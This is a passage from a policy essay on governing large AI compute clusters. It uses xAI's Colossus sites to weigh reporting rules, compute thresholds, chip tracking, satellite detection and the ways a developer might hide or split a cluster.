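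Regulators also depend on what developers tell them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that neither the EU law nor the 2023 order created an independent technical way to check whether a company had reported its training compute accurately or disclosed every training run. Air regulators have better tools because they can require a test of a turbine's exhaust.

*Beyond Training* (2026) argues that existing rules on compute were designed for training, with few assumptions about the computing used to run finished models. A site like Colossus can switch between the two uses without visible change to the building.

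### Do rules come too late?

Colossus gives some support to the view that rules should apply before a cluster starts running. xAI built it within months, so a rule that applied only once it was running would have given officials no time to prepare. If xAI added GPUs at a steady rate between Epoch's counts for 11 August and 2 September 2024, the cluster passed 10^20 operations per second, at 8-bit precision, around 19 August, two weeks before Musk announced it.

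Fixed thresholds also become outdated quickly. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since Colossus 1 launched. By June 2026, Colossus 2 had about 22 times the computing power, measured at 8-bit precision, that the 2023 order set as its threshold. A government that keeps the old threshold has to oversee more and more clusters, but if it raises the threshold, it may miss dangerous models that now need less compute.

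Sastry and colleagues' argument for regulating development is a reason to act early, but it doesn't resolve the political objection that a government may protect a builder it depends on. The Justice Department defended xAI's power supply partly on national security grounds. When TVA, a federally owned utility, welcomed SpaceX to its grid, it said the project would "help the US lead in Super Intelligence". An agency that regards a cluster as a national asset may be slow to restrict it, even if the agency knows exactly what the cluster contains.

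This matters most for international agreements, in which each government would have to police its own companies. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examine the technical side of such agreements in *How to Catch a GPU*. They acknowledge that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems could defeat enforcement before any technical limit does, but they don't explain how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

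The comparison between air permits and AI regulation has limits. MDEQ and SCHD had no responsibility for AI. A federal AI regulator overseeing 15 companies could learn each company's plans in detail and would not have to interpret rules written for construction machinery. xAI also announced both sites early, and local groups counted turbines from photographs before the first cluster was complete, so the case gives little reason to think a company could build such a cluster in secret.

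The Memphis case gives reason to doubt that finding a cluster is enough to govern it, because officials knew about the turbines and let them run. An AI rule would have the same weakness if it required companies to report but left it unclear what a regulator could do next.

### Would controlling the chips work better?

Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking new chips is more reliable than searching for data centres. Under the system they describe, inspectors would follow every new AI chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. If tracking failed, governments could halt production, because only a few plants make the necessary parts.

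A system that tracked AI chips and allowed their delivery only to monitored sites would matter more than the speed of construction. xAI could have converted the Electrolux factory just as quickly, but it could not have received the chips there until the site was under monitoring. The regulator would decide before delivery, just as an air permit is meant to come before construction. Chip tracking would be harder to avoid than an air permit, because xAI depended on a single chip designer.

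No government runs a system like this for all AI chips, and setting one up would require rival countries to cooperate. If the officials in charge of deliveries could grant exemptions, a letter like MDEQ's could undermine the system just as much.

Satellite searches work well only for large data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100 chips. In a test they cite, a program that identifies data centres in satellite images found every site above that size but missed all four smaller ones. At launch, Colossus 1 used about 14 times the 10-megawatt threshold.

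These results may not hold if someone is trying to hide the site. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that one of the easiest ways to hide a data centre would be to disguise it as an ordinary industrial building. Deliveries and staff would attract little attention, and there would be little construction to see. xAI put Colossus 1 in a former appliance factory but did not try to disguise it. To keep it secret, xAI would have had to hide more than 100 megawatts of cooling and either a new substation or a row of noisy turbines.

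A developer could also divide the work among smaller sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) points out that every reporting threshold for clusters so far counts only computing speed. A cluster of chips with a lot of memory for their speed can hold a large model and still stay below such a threshold. The paper recommends counting memory as well.

Chip tracking starts with new chips, so it misses existing ones. Of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips in Epoch's data, researchers could trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for, ten times as many as Colossus 1 had when it opened.
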